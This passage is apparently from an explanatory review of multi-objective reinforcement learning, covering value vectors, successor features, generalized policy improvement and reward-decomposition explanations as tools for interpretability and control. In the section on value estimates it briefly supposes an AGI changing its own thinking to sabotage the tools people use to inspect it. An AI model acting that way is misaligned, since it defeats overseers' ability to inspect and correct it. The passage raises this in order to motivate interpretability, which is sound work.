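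| w = 0.8 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| any w | 10w | 10(1 − w) | 4 |

The balanced plan, (4, 4), scores 4 for every w. One of the lopsided plans always scores at least 5, because either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so the balanced plan never has the highest weighted sum. If it gave (6, 6) instead, it would win for every w between 0.4 and 0.6.

The Pareto-optimal outcomes that score highest under at least one set of weights form the convex coverage set. On a graph, they lie on the outer edge of the shape that encloses all the outcomes. The outcome (4, 4) lies inside that edge, below the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), so no set of weights selects it. Whether this matters depends on what the person wants. Tossing a coin each morning to choose between the two lopsided plans would average (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both counts. But someone who needs a little of each every day would prefer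 (4, 4), and would have to use a nonlinear rule to get it.

### Computing every optimal policy at once

*Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* (Barrett and Narayanan, 2008) gave an algorithm that finds the whole convex coverage set. In its example, a guinea pig can visit one of four food stashes, worth (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.4) in hay and carrot. A guinea pig that gives hay more than 60 percent of the weight should go to the first, one that gives carrot more than 60 percent should go to the second, and any other should go to the third. No weighting makes the fourth the best choice, even though no other stash dominates it.

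Their algorithm, convex hull value iteration, extends a standard method called value iteration, which applies when the agent knows how its surroundings respond to its actions. Ordinary value iteration goes through all states and actions repeatedly and sets the value of each action to its reward plus the discounted value of the best action available next. Barrett and Narayanan store a set of vectors for each action instead of a single number:

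Q̊(s, a) ← E[r(s, a) + γ hull ⋃ₐ′ Q̊(s′, a′)]

Here r(s, a) is the vector of component rewards, ⋃ combines the vectors of all the next actions into one set, and "hull" removes those that no weights would select.

In the delivery example, the robot in A can choose between (2, 6) and (9, −2), and it keeps both because each is best under some weights. It would drop a third route worth (4, 3), which is never the best of the three, although neither of the others dominates it. Driving to A earns nothing in itself, so this action has the same set, {(2, 6), (9, −2)}. Driving to B has the set {(5, 5)}. At the start, the robot combines the two sets and keeps all three vectors. When the owner sets or changes the weights, the robot only has to compare three weighted totals and doesn't need to learn anything new. If parcels have less than 25 percent of the weight, it drives to A and takes a1. Above about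 64 percent, it drives to A and takes a2, and in between it drives to B.

The main drawback is that the sets can become very large. In the worst case, every possible policy is optimal for some weights. With only 10 states and 4 actions, that would be 4¹⁰, or about a million policies. The work per update also grows steeply with the number of components. With four components and 10 vectors in each set, a straightforward implementation could need on the order of 10,000 times as much work as ordinary value iteration. Real problems can require far fewer policies. Barrett and Narayanan tested a small strategy game in which an agent carries two resources home past two enemies, and found that just six policies covered all the sensible weightings. They judged the extra work acceptable for about five components or fewer.

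### One network for all weights

A video game has too many states to list a set of value vectors for each one. In *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019) trained one neural network that takes the state and the weights on the goals as inputs and gives a value vector for each action. The agent multiplies each vector by the weights and takes the action with the highest total. Each setting of the weights therefore has its own policy, and the vectors the network gives for those weights describe that policy.

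During training, the agent draws random weights for each episode, acts according to them and stores the transitions with their component rewards. When it later replays a stored transition, it also updates the network for many other randomly drawn weights. This is hindsight relabelling with weights in place of goals. *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the same kind of relabelling to a newer weight-conditioned method.

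Yang and colleagues' main innovation is how they choose the target of the update. Suppose the robot has just left the depot and must choose a district, and it is updating its estimates for weights of 0.7 on parcels and 0.3 on tips. For these weights, the network predicts (5, 5) for B and, wrongly, (2, 6) for A. Their weighted totals are 5 and 3.2, so an ordinary update would use (5, 5) as the target. But the agent has already discovered route a2 while training with all the weight on parcels, and for those weights the network predicts (9, −2) for A. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, this vector is worth 6.3 − 0.6 = 5.7. The method, envelope Q-learning, searches over other weights as well as over actions, so it finds this vector and uses it as the target. The agent can therefore use what it learned for one trade-off when learning the others. In practice, the method searches only a random sample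 of weights.

Envelope Q-learning was tested in four settings, always against a simpler version that searched over actions only. In one, the agent walked down a branching tree to one of 64 fruits. Each fruit had different amounts of six nutrients and was the best choice for some weights. Envelope Q-learning scored 0.987 on a measure that combines how many of the best fruits an agent finds with how few inferior ones it picks, compared with 0.914 for the simpler version. In a restaurant-booking dialogue, where the agent had to balance success against brevity, average utility was 2.65 compared with 2.38. In Super Mario Bros. with five reward components, average utility was 321 compared with 163, but the size of that advantage is uncertain because the standard deviations over five runs were 147 and 78.

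Yang and colleagues also varied the number of fruits. Both methods were close to optimal with 32 and did worse with 128. One network can evidently represent many policies, but the number is limited, at least for a given amount of training. *From Intents to Actions* (2026) similarly argues that envelope Q-learning has poor coverage and learns slowly because a single actor has to explore every combination of state, action and weights.

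*PCHC* (2026), however, compares a single weight-conditioned policy for controlling humanoid robots with policies each trained for one fixed set of weights, and concludes that the shared policy is as effective. For language models, *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) likewise reports that one shared policy reached trade-offs comparable to those of separately trained policies.

### Does it cost several times as much?

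Byrnes kept a single policy partly because he expected that using several would multiply the computation required by "a factor-of-several". He wrote that different reward functions would seem to require building several policies in parallel, with no obvious way to interpolate between them.

If each goal has its own network and training run, the amount of training grows in proportion to the number of goals. It need not grow that fast if the goals share a network. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful measurements. It uses Craftax, a survival game that generates a new world for every episode, and defines 512 goals ranging from collecting one piece of wood to reaching the deepest dungeon levels. Relabelling every transition with all 512 goals would multiply the training data by 512. The paper's method, LEO,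 instead leaves the goal out of the input and has the network output a value for every goal and every action in one pass.

LEO was 34 percent slower than an otherwise identical agent that learned only about the goal it was pursuing. Relabelling with every goal, one at a time, was 264 times slower than LEO.

The extra outputs add little computation, for the same reason as in a value vector. Byrnes did not apply this point to policies. An agent that picks the action with the highest value needs no separate actor, so 512 sets of values give 512 policies. LEO's network closely resembles the critic of SAC-D, but LEO updates each output using the best next action for that output's goal, whereas SAC-D updates all its outputs using the same next action.

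Agents with continuous actions do need an actor, and Byrnes's estimate is more accurate for them. Matthews and colleagues adapted LEO to a simulated ant in a maze, with an actor that outputs an action for every goal. Since the actions differ, the critic has to evaluate each separately. This reduced training speed by about 70 percent, so the same amount of experience took about 3.3 times as long to process. They used the simplest approach as a proof of concept and suggested another that would need less computation.

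Apart from any effect on processing speed, an agent with more to learn may need more experience or a larger network. LEO made progress on many hard goals but was often worse than simpler agents on easy ones. Matthews and colleagues attributed this to the fact that the network isn't given the goal it will have to pursue, so it must spread its capacity over all of them. Adding a second network, which takes the goal as an input and learns partly from the first, fixed the problem and gave the best results. In contrast, the robot arm of Andrychowicz and colleagues needed less training with many goals than with one. The total increase in training and computation seems to depend on how much the goals have in common. These experiments provide little evidence about rewards as different as the ones Byrnes had in mind, such as rewards for predicting speech sounds and for obeying a programmer's commands.

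His point about interpolation has a partial answer. A network that takes weights as an input will produce an action even for weights it was not trained on, and similar weights usually lead to similar behaviour. The best plan can still change abruptly, as when the delivery robot switches from B to a2 at 64 percent. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) proves that under a certain nonlinear rule, each setting of the weights has exactly one best outcome, which shifts only gradually as the weights change. The proof covers problems small enough to store in a table.

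### Can on-policy learning serve several rewards?

Byrnes's second reason was technical. Deep reinforcement learning needs on-policy learning, he wrote, and "that's impossible with multiple rewards at once".

This is partly right. An on-policy method can use a robot's experience of pursuing parcels to evaluate the parcel policy, but not to evaluate a policy that pursues tips. Barrett and Narayanan had already concluded in 2008 that an agent learning more than one policy at once can use only off-policy algorithms. But deep reinforcement learning doesn't have to be on-policy. Deep Q-networks, hindsight relabelling, envelope Q-learning, LEO and soft actor-critic are all off-policy, and most of them existed when Byrnes wrote his post.

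An on-policy agent can also handle several rewards by drawing a goal or a set of weights, w, at the start of each episode and treating it as part of its observations. Formally, the agent has a single policy, π(a|s, w), in a larger problem whose states include w. It learns about each value of w only from the episodes in which it followed that value, so the learning is on-policy.

In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) built such an agent, D3PO, on PPO, the on-policy method that Munn and colleagues had used for robots. D3PO has one actor and a critic with a head for each reward component, and both take the weights as an input. The critic's predictions are unweighted, but it still needs the weights because they determine what the actor will do next and therefore how much of each component the actor will collect.

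After each batch of episodes, D3PO computes a separate advantage for every component. PPO normally limits how far one update can change the probability of an action. D3PO applies this limit to each component separately, then multiplies the results by their weights and adds them. If it added the components first, a gain on one could cancel a loss on another before the actor learned from either. Ambadkar and colleagues found that components pulled the actor in opposing directions in 36 to 53 percent of training steps.

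Training also had to keep the actor from ignoring the weights and settling on one safe compromise for all of them. An additional training term compares the actor's behaviour under two slightly different sets of weights and penalizes the actor unless the difference in behaviour matches the difference in weights. Without this term, or with the weights applied early, the simulated humanoid ended up moving the same way whatever weights it received.

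In tests with two to nine components, the full version of D3PO found a better range of trade-offs than the rival methods. The standard measure, hypervolume, is the size of the region of outcomes that an agent's solutions dominate. On the two-component humanoid task, D3PO's hypervolume was 4.03 and the best rival's was 2.08. On the nine-component task, three of the five rivals did not finish within five days. Ambadkar and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves and acknowledge that their results differ from the published ones, partly because they used newer versions of the tasks and counted training steps more strictly.

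D3PO combines components by a weighted sum, so it cannot be relied on to find outcomes outside the convex coverage set. It also rescales the signal for each component separately, which Munn and colleagues had deliberately avoided. If a user gives a component a weight of 0.5, that weight therefore applies to the rescaled signal and may not have the same effect as it would on the original reward.

In their Craftax experiments, Matthews and colleagues included an ordinary PPO agent that received one goal at a time. It did relatively well in a simpler version of the game with 136 goals but poorly in the version with 512. Most episodes ended without the agent reaching its goal, and because PPO is on-policy, it could not reuse them to learn about goals the agent had reached by accident. The best agent in both versions was a PPO actor trained alongside a LEO network. The actor gathered experience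 for one goal at a time, while the LEO network learned about all the other goals from the same experience and passed what it learned to the actor.

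## Designs that have several values and several policies

D3PO combines a value vector with a multi-goal policy, but these are separate choices. A designer decides how many values the agent estimates for each policy, and also how many policies it learns:

| | One policy | Several policies |
|---|---|---|
| One value for each policy | Ordinary Q-learning | Goal-conditioned agents, such as LEO |
| Several values for each policy | SAC-D | Successor-feature agents with stored policies, envelope Q-learning, D3PO |

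A goal-conditioned agent has many policies, but for each one it predicts only the reward for that policy's own goal. An agent with several values and several policies can predict how much of each reward component every policy would collect. With two components and two policies, the delivery robot would make four predictions for each action.

Each of LEO's outputs belongs to a different policy, while all of SAC-D's belong to the same policy, so the number of outputs alone doesn't determine where a network goes in the table.

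### Horde, where every prediction has its own policy

Some systems don't fit into a single cell. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, described an architecture in which a robot learns many predictions in parallel, each with its own small learner, or demon. Four things define what a demon predicts: a policy π, a reward r, a rule γ for when to stop counting, and a final reward z for the moment of stopping. None of them has to match what the robot as a whole is doing or pursuing. Together they specify a general value function:

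q(s, a; π, γ, r, z) = E[G | s, a, π, γ]

G is the sum of the rewards r over all steps until the sum ends, plus a final reward z. One demon predicted how soon the robot would hit an obstacle. Its policy was always to drive forward. Its reward was 1 on every step, its final reward was 0, and the sum ended when the front proximity sensor passed a threshold, so the value was the number of steps left before impact. The robot learned this value while switching between driving forward, reversing and resting.

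A prediction demon like this one evaluates a policy that someone has specified. A control demon learns its own policy, which always takes the action that the demon estimates to have the highest value. In one experiment, eight control demons each learned to maximize the reading of a different sensor while the robot turned left, turned right or stopped at random. After 100,000 steps, all eight had learned near-optimal policies, although the robot had never followed any of them during training. A single demon that controlled the robot while learning needed about 25,000 steps, so training the eight together took about half as many steps as eight separate runs would have.

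Those eight demons had one value for each of several policies, like a goal-conditioned agent. But a prediction demon can also evaluate a control demon's policy, for example by predicting how bright the light will be if the robot follows a wall to its end. One could build Byrnes's proposal this way, with one control demon for the total reward and one prediction demon for each component, all evaluating the control demon's policy at the same discount rate. Horde can therefore contain any of the designs in the table, and one has to group its demons by policy to count the values for each policy.

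The same research group had already built a mobile robot that learned and made thousands of accurate predictions ten times a second, all from a single set of features (Modayil, White and colleagues, 2012, *Acquiring a Broad Range of Empirical Knowledge in Real Time*). *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (White, Modayil and Sutton, 2012) described the robot's limitation as learning about only one policy at a time. The robot's speed supports Byrnes's view that extra value estimates take little computation, although its learners were much simpler than deep networks.

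### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, considered an agent whose surroundings stay the same while its reward changes. They wrote the expected reward for each step as a weighted sum of features:

r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w = φ₁w₁ + … + φ_d w_d

φ (phi) is a list of d measurements of what happens on that step, such as parcels delivered and tips received. w is a list of what each measurement is worth. The dot stands for the inner product, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

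The successor features of an action, written ψ (psi), are the discounted future totals of these measurements. As with any value, they assume a policy:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[φₜ₊₁ + γφₜ₊₂ + γ²φₜ₊₃ + … | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a, π]

The weights are the same on every step, so one can take them outside the average, just as with a value vector. The action value under any weights is then

Q^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a) · w

Successor features also obey a recursion of the same form as ordinary values:

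ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ(s, a, s′) + γψ^π(s′, a′)]

where a′ is the action that π takes in s′. The features have simply taken the place of the reward, so an agent can learn ψ by temporal-difference learning. With parcels and tips as the features, driving to A under the delivery robot's original policy has the successor features (2, 6).

If the features are the reward components, successor features are the same as a value vector. But a feature doesn't have to be part of the current reward. The robot could track kilometres driven with a weight of zero, and its owner could later change the weight to penalize driving. If no one supplies the weights, the agent can estimate them by regression, finding those that best predict the rewards it has observed. Barreto and colleagues also had agents learn the features from data.

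The weighted sum can also include nonlinear combinations of quantities. For example, the product of parcels and tips on each step can be a feature of its own, provided that a person or a learning procedure has included it before the owner asks for it.

### Does this avoid learning several policies?

A commenter on *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* told Byrnes that successor features were "exactly the thing" he had in mind, a multidimensional value function without multidimensional policy learning. The commenter added that Barreto and colleagues were addressing one of Byrnes's two motivations, that agents adapt slowly after their reward changes.

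The description is correct for the successor features of one policy. An agent could learn ψ for its current policy, use the weighted total to train that policy, and never learn a second policy. It would be the agent Byrnes proposed.

Barreto and colleagues tested a different transfer method. Whenever the task changes, their agent stores the successor features it has learned and starts a new set for a new policy. In their first experiment, it went through 250 tasks. The agent adapted quickly, but it could draw on everything it had stored from earlier tasks. The results are therefore evidence for having several values and several policies, but they don't show how well Byrnes's single policy would have done.

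### Generalized policy improvement

When the weights change, the agent needs a way to choose among its stored policies. It could evaluate each one from the starting state and follow the best, but this would commit it to a single policy for the whole task. Generalized policy improvement makes the choice again in every state:

π(s) ∈ argmaxₐ maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a) · w

For each action, the agent scores the successor features of every stored policy with the current weights and keeps the highest score. It then takes the action with the highest score.

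Suppose the delivery robot has stored a second policy, which counts only parcels. Under this policy, the vector for driving to A is (9, −2), because the robot would take route a2 there. The vector for driving to B is (5, 5) under both policies. The owner now gives parcels a weight of 1 and tips a weight of 0. Driving to A scores 2 under the original policy and 9 under the parcels-only policy, so the robot uses the higher score, 9. Driving to B scores 5. The robot therefore drives to A, compares the two routes, takes a2 and delivers 9 parcels instead of the 5 it would deliver by driving to B.

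Generalized policy improvement applies the weights to each vector as a whole before it takes the maximum. This avoids the error of separate Q-learners, which combine the 9 parcels of one route with the 6 in tips of the other. With equal weights, driving to A scores 8 or 7 instead of 15, so the robot correctly drives to B.

Barreto and colleagues proved that, if the estimates are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy, from every state. This is because an agent that took the highest-scoring action and then followed the policy behind that score would get exactly that score. The agent later departs from this plan only when some stored policy would score at least as high from the state it has reached, so departing cannot make it worse off.

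The new policy can be better than all the stored ones and still not be the best possible. Suppose district A has a third route, a3, worth 7 parcels and 4 in tips, and the robot has stored only a parcels-only and a tips-only policy. Both drive to A, where one takes a2 and the other takes a1. With equal weights, they earn 7 and 8. Generalized policy improvement gives driving to A a score of 8 and driving to B a score of 10, so the robot drives to B and earns 10, more than either stored policy. Driving to A and taking a3 would have earned 11, but the robot misses this plan because neither stored policy takes a3.

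The scores don't always describe what the agent will do, either. With weights of 0.7 on parcels and 0.3 on tips, the same robot drives to A because the vector (9, −2) scores 5.7. Once there, it compares the routes themselves and takes a3, which scores 6.1. The owner gets 7 parcels and 4 in tips instead of the predicted 9 and −2. The guarantee covers only the weighted total, so individual components can turn out lower than predicted.

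### How much the agent can lose

In practice, the estimates contain errors. If none of the stored action values is wrong by more than ε (epsilon), the first theorem of Barreto and colleagues becomes

Q^π(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

where Qᵢ is the true value of stored policy i under the current weights. With γ = 0.9 and errors of up to 0.1, the new policy can fall short of the best stored one by at most 2. An agent that improves a single policy from inaccurate values faces the same penalty.

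A second theorem compares the new policy with the best possible policy for the current weights w. It assumes that each stored policy i is optimal for its own weights wᵢ:

Q*(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) ≤ (2/(1 − γ)) · (φ_max · minᵢ ‖w − wᵢ‖ + ε)

φ_max is the largest size that the features can have on any step, and ‖w − wᵢ‖ is the distance between the current weights and those of policy i. The theorem thus makes precise the idea that an agent should do well on a task if it has already solved a similar one.

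The bound is informative only at short distances. With γ = 0.9, exact estimates, features of size at most 1 and weights of length 1, the loss is at most 2 if the nearest stored weights are 0.1 away, and at most 20 if they are 1 away. The second limit adds no information, because returns in this example always lie between −10 and 10, so no policy could lose more than 20. Actual losses can be much smaller than the bound, because it has to hold for every environment.

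The first experiment used four simulated rooms containing three classes of objects. The agent had to collect the good objects, avoid the bad ones and reach a goal, and the worth of each class changed every 20,000 steps. The agent's average return was more than twice that of a rival method that also reused old policies, which itself did about twice as well as plain Q-learning. Versions that learned their own features performed well sooner than the version with exact features. Barreto and colleagues suggested that the learned features were active in more situations and so gave the agent more frequent feedback.

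In the second experiment, a simulated arm with two joints had to reach 12 targets but could train on only four. Training on one target improved its performance on all the others, including the eight it never trained on. Each step of experience updated the successor features of all four policies, so the agent didn't need to gather separate data for each policy.

### Inaccurate features and changed surroundings

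Generalized policy improvement takes a maximum over the stored policies' value estimates, so one policy with inflated estimates can mislead the agent. In *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Shrirao, Priyadarshi and Diddigi (2026) traced some of the inaccuracy to the usual way of learning successor features. The target of a temporal-difference update includes the network's own prediction for the next state, but the usual update treats the target as fixed, which can make learning with neural networks oscillate or diverge. Their method accounts for how changing the network also changes the target. It achieved the highest final return in all five test domains, with negligible extra computation.

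Accurate features can also go out of date. If roadworks closed route a2, the vector (9, −2) would be wrong under any weights. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to surroundings that change along with the reward. It treats the world's response to actions, like the reward, as a weighted sum, with weights for conditions such as friction or wind. The agent can then supply new weights for both, but its predictions use the new conditions only for the first step and assume the old ones afterwards. The paper's version of the loss bound therefore has extra terms that grow with the difference between the old and new conditions and are zero when the two are the same.

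On grid tasks with unseen combinations of reward and conditions, the method reached a policy accuracy of 93.6 percent, compared with 86.7 percent for an earlier successor-feature method. Its accuracy was 86.8 percent when only the rewards varied during training and 91.3 percent when only the conditions varied. Training on varied rewards alone evidently did not prepare the agent well for new conditions.

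### Which policies to store

Barreto and colleagues suggested storing a new policy only when its weights are far enough from those already in memory. A more demanding aim is to store enough policies to guarantee the best result under every possible set of weights. Alegre (2023) described an algorithm that uses generalized policy improvement to learn a set of policies with this guarantee. One such set is the convex coverage set, but its size often grows exponentially with the number of features.

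The Option Keyboard, which Barreto and others introduced in 2019, makes better use of a small set of stored policies. It adds a meta-policy that chooses weights in each state, and the agent applies generalized policy improvement with those weights instead of the owner's. The name comes from an analogy in which the stored policies are piano keys and each choice of weights is a chord.

This solves the problem of the third route. The owner still wants parcels and tips to count equally. At the depot, the meta-policy can put all the weight on parcels, so driving to A scores 9 and driving to B scores 5. In A, it can switch to equal weights, under which a3 scores 11 and beats the other two routes. The robot then earns 11, the best possible total, with the same two stored policies. It can reach all four outcomes in this example's convex coverage set: (2, 6), (5, 5), (7, 4) and (9, −2).

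The stored policies still have to be the right ones. Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, gave a method for finding them:

1. The agent learns one policy, for instance with equal weights on all features.
2. It trains the meta-policy on a selection of weightings, including those at which the best known policy changes.
3. It looks for weightings under which some action would do better than anything the meta-policy can produce from the stored policies.
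4. If it finds any, it learns a new policy for one of them, discards stored policies that have become redundant and returns to step 2. Otherwise it stops.

The result is provably optimal for every weighting and needs no more stored policies than the convex coverage set contains. The proof assumes that training finds the best meta-policy and the best policy for each weighting, which neural networks may fail to do.

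The method was tested against one that builds a convex coverage set and combines its policies by generalized policy improvement. Both had the same amount of experience for each stored policy, but the new method had to use half of it to train the meta-policy. In a mining task with three features, the new method performed almost optimally with only two or three stored policies. In a task where a robot arm had to move a block, its advantage grew as the number of features increased from two to eight.

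The agent stores fewer policies but must also learn the meta-policy. Alegre and colleagues argue that the meta-policy is usually easier to learn than another ordinary policy, because the same weights often remain suitable for many steps. In a driving simulation, for example, the agent used one policy to accelerate for ten steps, switched to another to move into the right-hand lane, and ten steps later returned to the first policy. They reported that the total computing time was similar to or lower than that of the rival methods.

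### Zero-shot reinforcement learning

Zero-shot reinforcement learning is the study of agents that can take on a new reward without further training. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) sorts the field's methods by what they learn. A direct method learns a value function that takes the reward, or an encoding of it, as an input. The simplest case is a goal-conditioned agent, where the goal encodes the reward. A compositional method learns something it can use to compute the values once it knows the reward, as with successor features and weights.

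The field's usual definition rules out further training, planning and "substantial computation" once the agent receives the new reward. Di Ventura and colleagues pointed out that nobody had specified how much computation is substantial. As the strictest standard, they proposed that the amount of computation should not depend on how many policies the agent has learned. Generalized policy improvement does not meet this standard, because an agent with 250 stored policies has to score all of them for every action.

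Universal successor features pass it. A single network, ψ(s, a, w), takes the weights as an input and predicts the successor features of the best policy for those weights. The agent only has to enter the new weights and compare the actions:

π(s) ∈ argmaxₐ ψ(s, a, w) · w

The network in envelope Q-learning has the same form. An agent with this kind of network no longer has to search a list of policies, but the network has to generalize to weights it wasn't trained on.

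Forward-backward representations learn their features, so a designer does not have to choose them. One network, B, summarizes each state as a short list of numbers. Given a new reward r, the agent averages B(s)r(s) over a sample of states to get a code z for that reward. A second network, F, takes the code as an input, and the action value is F(s, a, z) · z. In theory, this works for any bounded reward that depends on the state, but in practice B's output is too short to preserve every distinction that a reward might depend on.

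Di Ventura and colleagues attributed the losses of all these methods to three sources. The agent may fail to find the best policy for the reward, its code or weights may misrepresent the reward, and its learned predictions may be inaccurate. Universal successor features avoid the loss from searching a limited list of policies, but their predictions may be less accurate because one network has to cover every weighting. In a small test with four rooms, the methods had similar total errors and differed mainly in where the errors came from.

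The framework also covers an agent that stores predictions for only the policy that gathered its data. Such an agent can score each action under any new reward, but its predictions assume that it will then return to its old behaviour. Even if the data include every action in every state, the agent is not guaranteed to find the best policy. The delivery robot had this problem when it expected only 2 parcels from driving to A. Di Ventura and colleagues nevertheless cite a method from 2026 that works this way and has performed well in experiments.

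## What the value estimates explain about an agent's choices

An ordinary critic outputs one number for each option the agent considers. In *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, Byrnes complained that this number is useless for understanding the agent. Suppose someone finds that an AGI is thinking about how to change its own thinking. The change could be part of a plan to sabotage the tools people use to inspect it, or an improvement they would approve of. The value estimate is high in both cases, so it doesn't help people distinguish them.

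Byrnes argued that a value vector would let people see which reward component made a thought or action attractive, "no matter how indirect the path" between them. Suppose the delivery robot can polish its casing before it drives to district B. Polishing earns no reward itself and takes as long as delivering one parcel, but customers give a clean robot better tips. In parcels and tips, the value vector is (4, 7) for polishing first and (5, 5) for leaving at once. An ordinary critic would give the owner only the totals, 11 and 10, whereas the vector shows that the robot polishes first because of the tips.

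Each temporal-difference update moves information about rewards one step back, and a critic with separate outputs does this for each reward component. In principle, this can continue over any number of steps. Byrnes later gave the example of a way of thinking that helps with brainstorming, which helps with proving theorems, which helps with debugging code, and so on through ten more links to a reward. A person could see from the critic's outputs which component the chain leads to without understanding any of the links. In practice, each update relies on the next estimate, so errors also move back along the chain.

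Byrnes later called this "ersatz interpretability", meaning an inferior imitation of real interpretability, which in his view would let a person look at any part of a learned model and understand what it does, how and why. A value vector provides only a fixed set of estimates, one for each output.

The list can include quantities that are not part of the reward. For example, a designer could add an output that predicts how often the robot will enter a pedestrian area, and give it a weight of zero. This estimate can't explain why the robot chose an action, but it can warn the owner of a side effect. Actors tend to learn actions that the critic overrates, but an estimate with zero weight has the advantage that training doesn't push the actor towards actions that distort it. A commenter on Byrnes's post mentioned OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, as a precedent. Its developers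 used extra prediction outputs mostly for diagnostics.

### Reward difference explanations

The vector for a single action can be misleading about why an agent prefers that action. Under the same policy, the delivery robot's values for parcels and tips are (5, 5) if it drives to B and (2, 6) if it drives to A. B is better by 3 on parcels and worse by 1 on tips, so the robot prefers B entirely because of the parcels, even though the two values in B's vector are equal.

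Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, built their explanations on this comparison. To explain why an agent in state s prefers action a₁ to action a₂, they subtract one value vector from the other:

Δ(s, a₁, a₂) = Q(s, a₁) − Q(s, a₂)

"Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition" explains why an agent prefers one action to another by subtracting the second action's value from the first's, separately for each reward component. It calls the result a reward difference explanation and shows it as a bar chart with one bar for each component. Positive bars are reasons for the preference, and negative bars are reasons against it. If every component has a weight of 1, the bars add up to the difference between the two actions' total values.

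The method needs accurate values for actions that the agent rejects, so the agent must try those actions during training. Sarsa's values then include the effects of random moves, and the values from separate Q-learners do not all describe the same policy. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore updated every component using the next action with the highest total value. They proved that when the values are stored in a table, each component's estimate converges to its true value under the optimal policy.

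### Minimal sufficient explanations

An agent with a dozen reward components produces a dozen bars, which can overwhelm a reader. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore defined a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the components needed to justify the preference. Suppose the delivery robot has five components and prefers the main road to the back streets, with these differences:

| Component | Difference in favour of the main road |
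|---|---|
| Parcels | +6 |
| Tips | +3 |
| Punctuality | +1 |
| Energy use | −7 |
| Wear on the wheels | −1 |

The procedure has four steps:

1. Add up the disadvantages. Here they come to 7 + 1 = 8.
2. Collect advantages, starting with the largest, until their sum is greater than this. Parcels give 6, which is too little, and parcels and tips give 9. These two are the critical reasons in favour.
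3. Leave out the smallest reason collected. This leaves 6, an advantage that is just insufficient.
4. Collect disadvantages, starting with the largest, until their sum is greater than that. Energy use gives 7, so it is the only critical reason against.

The explanation is that parcels and tips together outweigh everything against the main road, and that both are needed because neither 6 nor 3 alone would outweigh the energy penalty of 7. This explanation uses three components instead of five.

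Both lists are empty when nothing counts against the preferred action, and the procedure doesn't shorten the explanation when every component is needed. It also selects components by size, so it can leave out the one a reader cares about most. The summary would omit a small safety component, like the wear on the wheels, so anyone looking for danger would do better to read the full list of components.

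### A choice in the game of Gopher

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, worked out a reward difference explanation for an agent that plays Gopher. In this video game, a farmer protects carrots from a gopher that tunnels up from below. The agent earned 0.8 for hitting the gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole. In one situation it preferred moving left to moving left and striking at the same time. The component values were:

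| Action | Gopher | Ground | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.882 | 0.683 | 1.565 |
| Left and strike | 0.486 | 0.730 | 1.216 |
| Difference | +0.396 | −0.047 | +0.349 |

The agent moves left because it predicts more reward from the gopher. Filling holes counts slightly against the move, although it supplies more than 40 percent of the total value of moving left. From the first row alone, a reader could easily conclude that both components counted in favor of the move.

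The numbers do not show how moving left leads to more hits. Lu and colleagues inferred that the agent was getting into position to strike upwards as the gopher emerged, which could earn a double reward. They based this on the next few frames and on masks that show which parts of the screen the network uses for each component. They acknowledged that some of these conclusions were subjective.

Even the column headings required some interpretation, because this version of the agent received only the total reward and learned its own way of splitting it. Lu and colleagues then checked by hand which part concerned the gopher. In Byrnes's proposal, the designer defines the components, so their names are known from the start.

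### Finding faults in an agent

Component values have been most clearly useful to people who build agents. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained agents on a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure. An agent made of separate Q-learners stopped directly below the best treasure and walked into a wall until the episode ended. It did this because, for every move that kept the episode going, its component values included rewards for both the gold and the treasure. The gold estimate assumed that the agent would go for the gold next, while the treasure estimate assumed that it would take the treasure, which ends the episode. The total value alone would have shown that the agent preferred to walk into the wall, but not that it was counting a reward for gold it would never collect.

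In another experiment, agents were trained to land a simulated spacecraft. The reward for this task includes a bonus for landing, penalties for crashing and using fuel, and several shaping rewards, which are extra rewards for signs of progress such as slowing down. The agents with consistent value vectors landed safely. Near the landing pad, however, their choices depended almost entirely on the shaping rewards for speed and distance, and hardly at all on the crash penalty. An agent can therefore behave well for reasons its designer didn't have in mind, and the designer cannot learn this by watching it land.

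The separate Q-learners did worse, and their value estimates favored crashing. In one state, the agent left its engines off because this scored better on fuel, speed and stability. Crashing ended the episode and therefore all the penalties. The researchers also found large positive estimates for components that can only be negative. They traced these to small positive errors that the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters, had produced early in training. The errors grew as the estimates were updated from one another. A single total could mask a positive error in one component.

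### The influence metric

A robot with continuous actions has too many possible actions to compare one by one. For such agents, *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* introduced a measure of how much each component affects the choice. MacGlashan and colleagues developed this measure alongside the SAC-D algorithm.

Ideally, one would remove a component from the reward, find the best policy for what remains, and measure how far its action differs from the original one. This would mean training a new agent for every component. MacGlashan and colleagues made two simplifications. They kept the values of the current policy and removed the component only from the total. Then, instead of searching for the best action with and without the component, they compared the directions in which a small change to the action would raise the total. Apart from a constant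 factor, the influence of component i is

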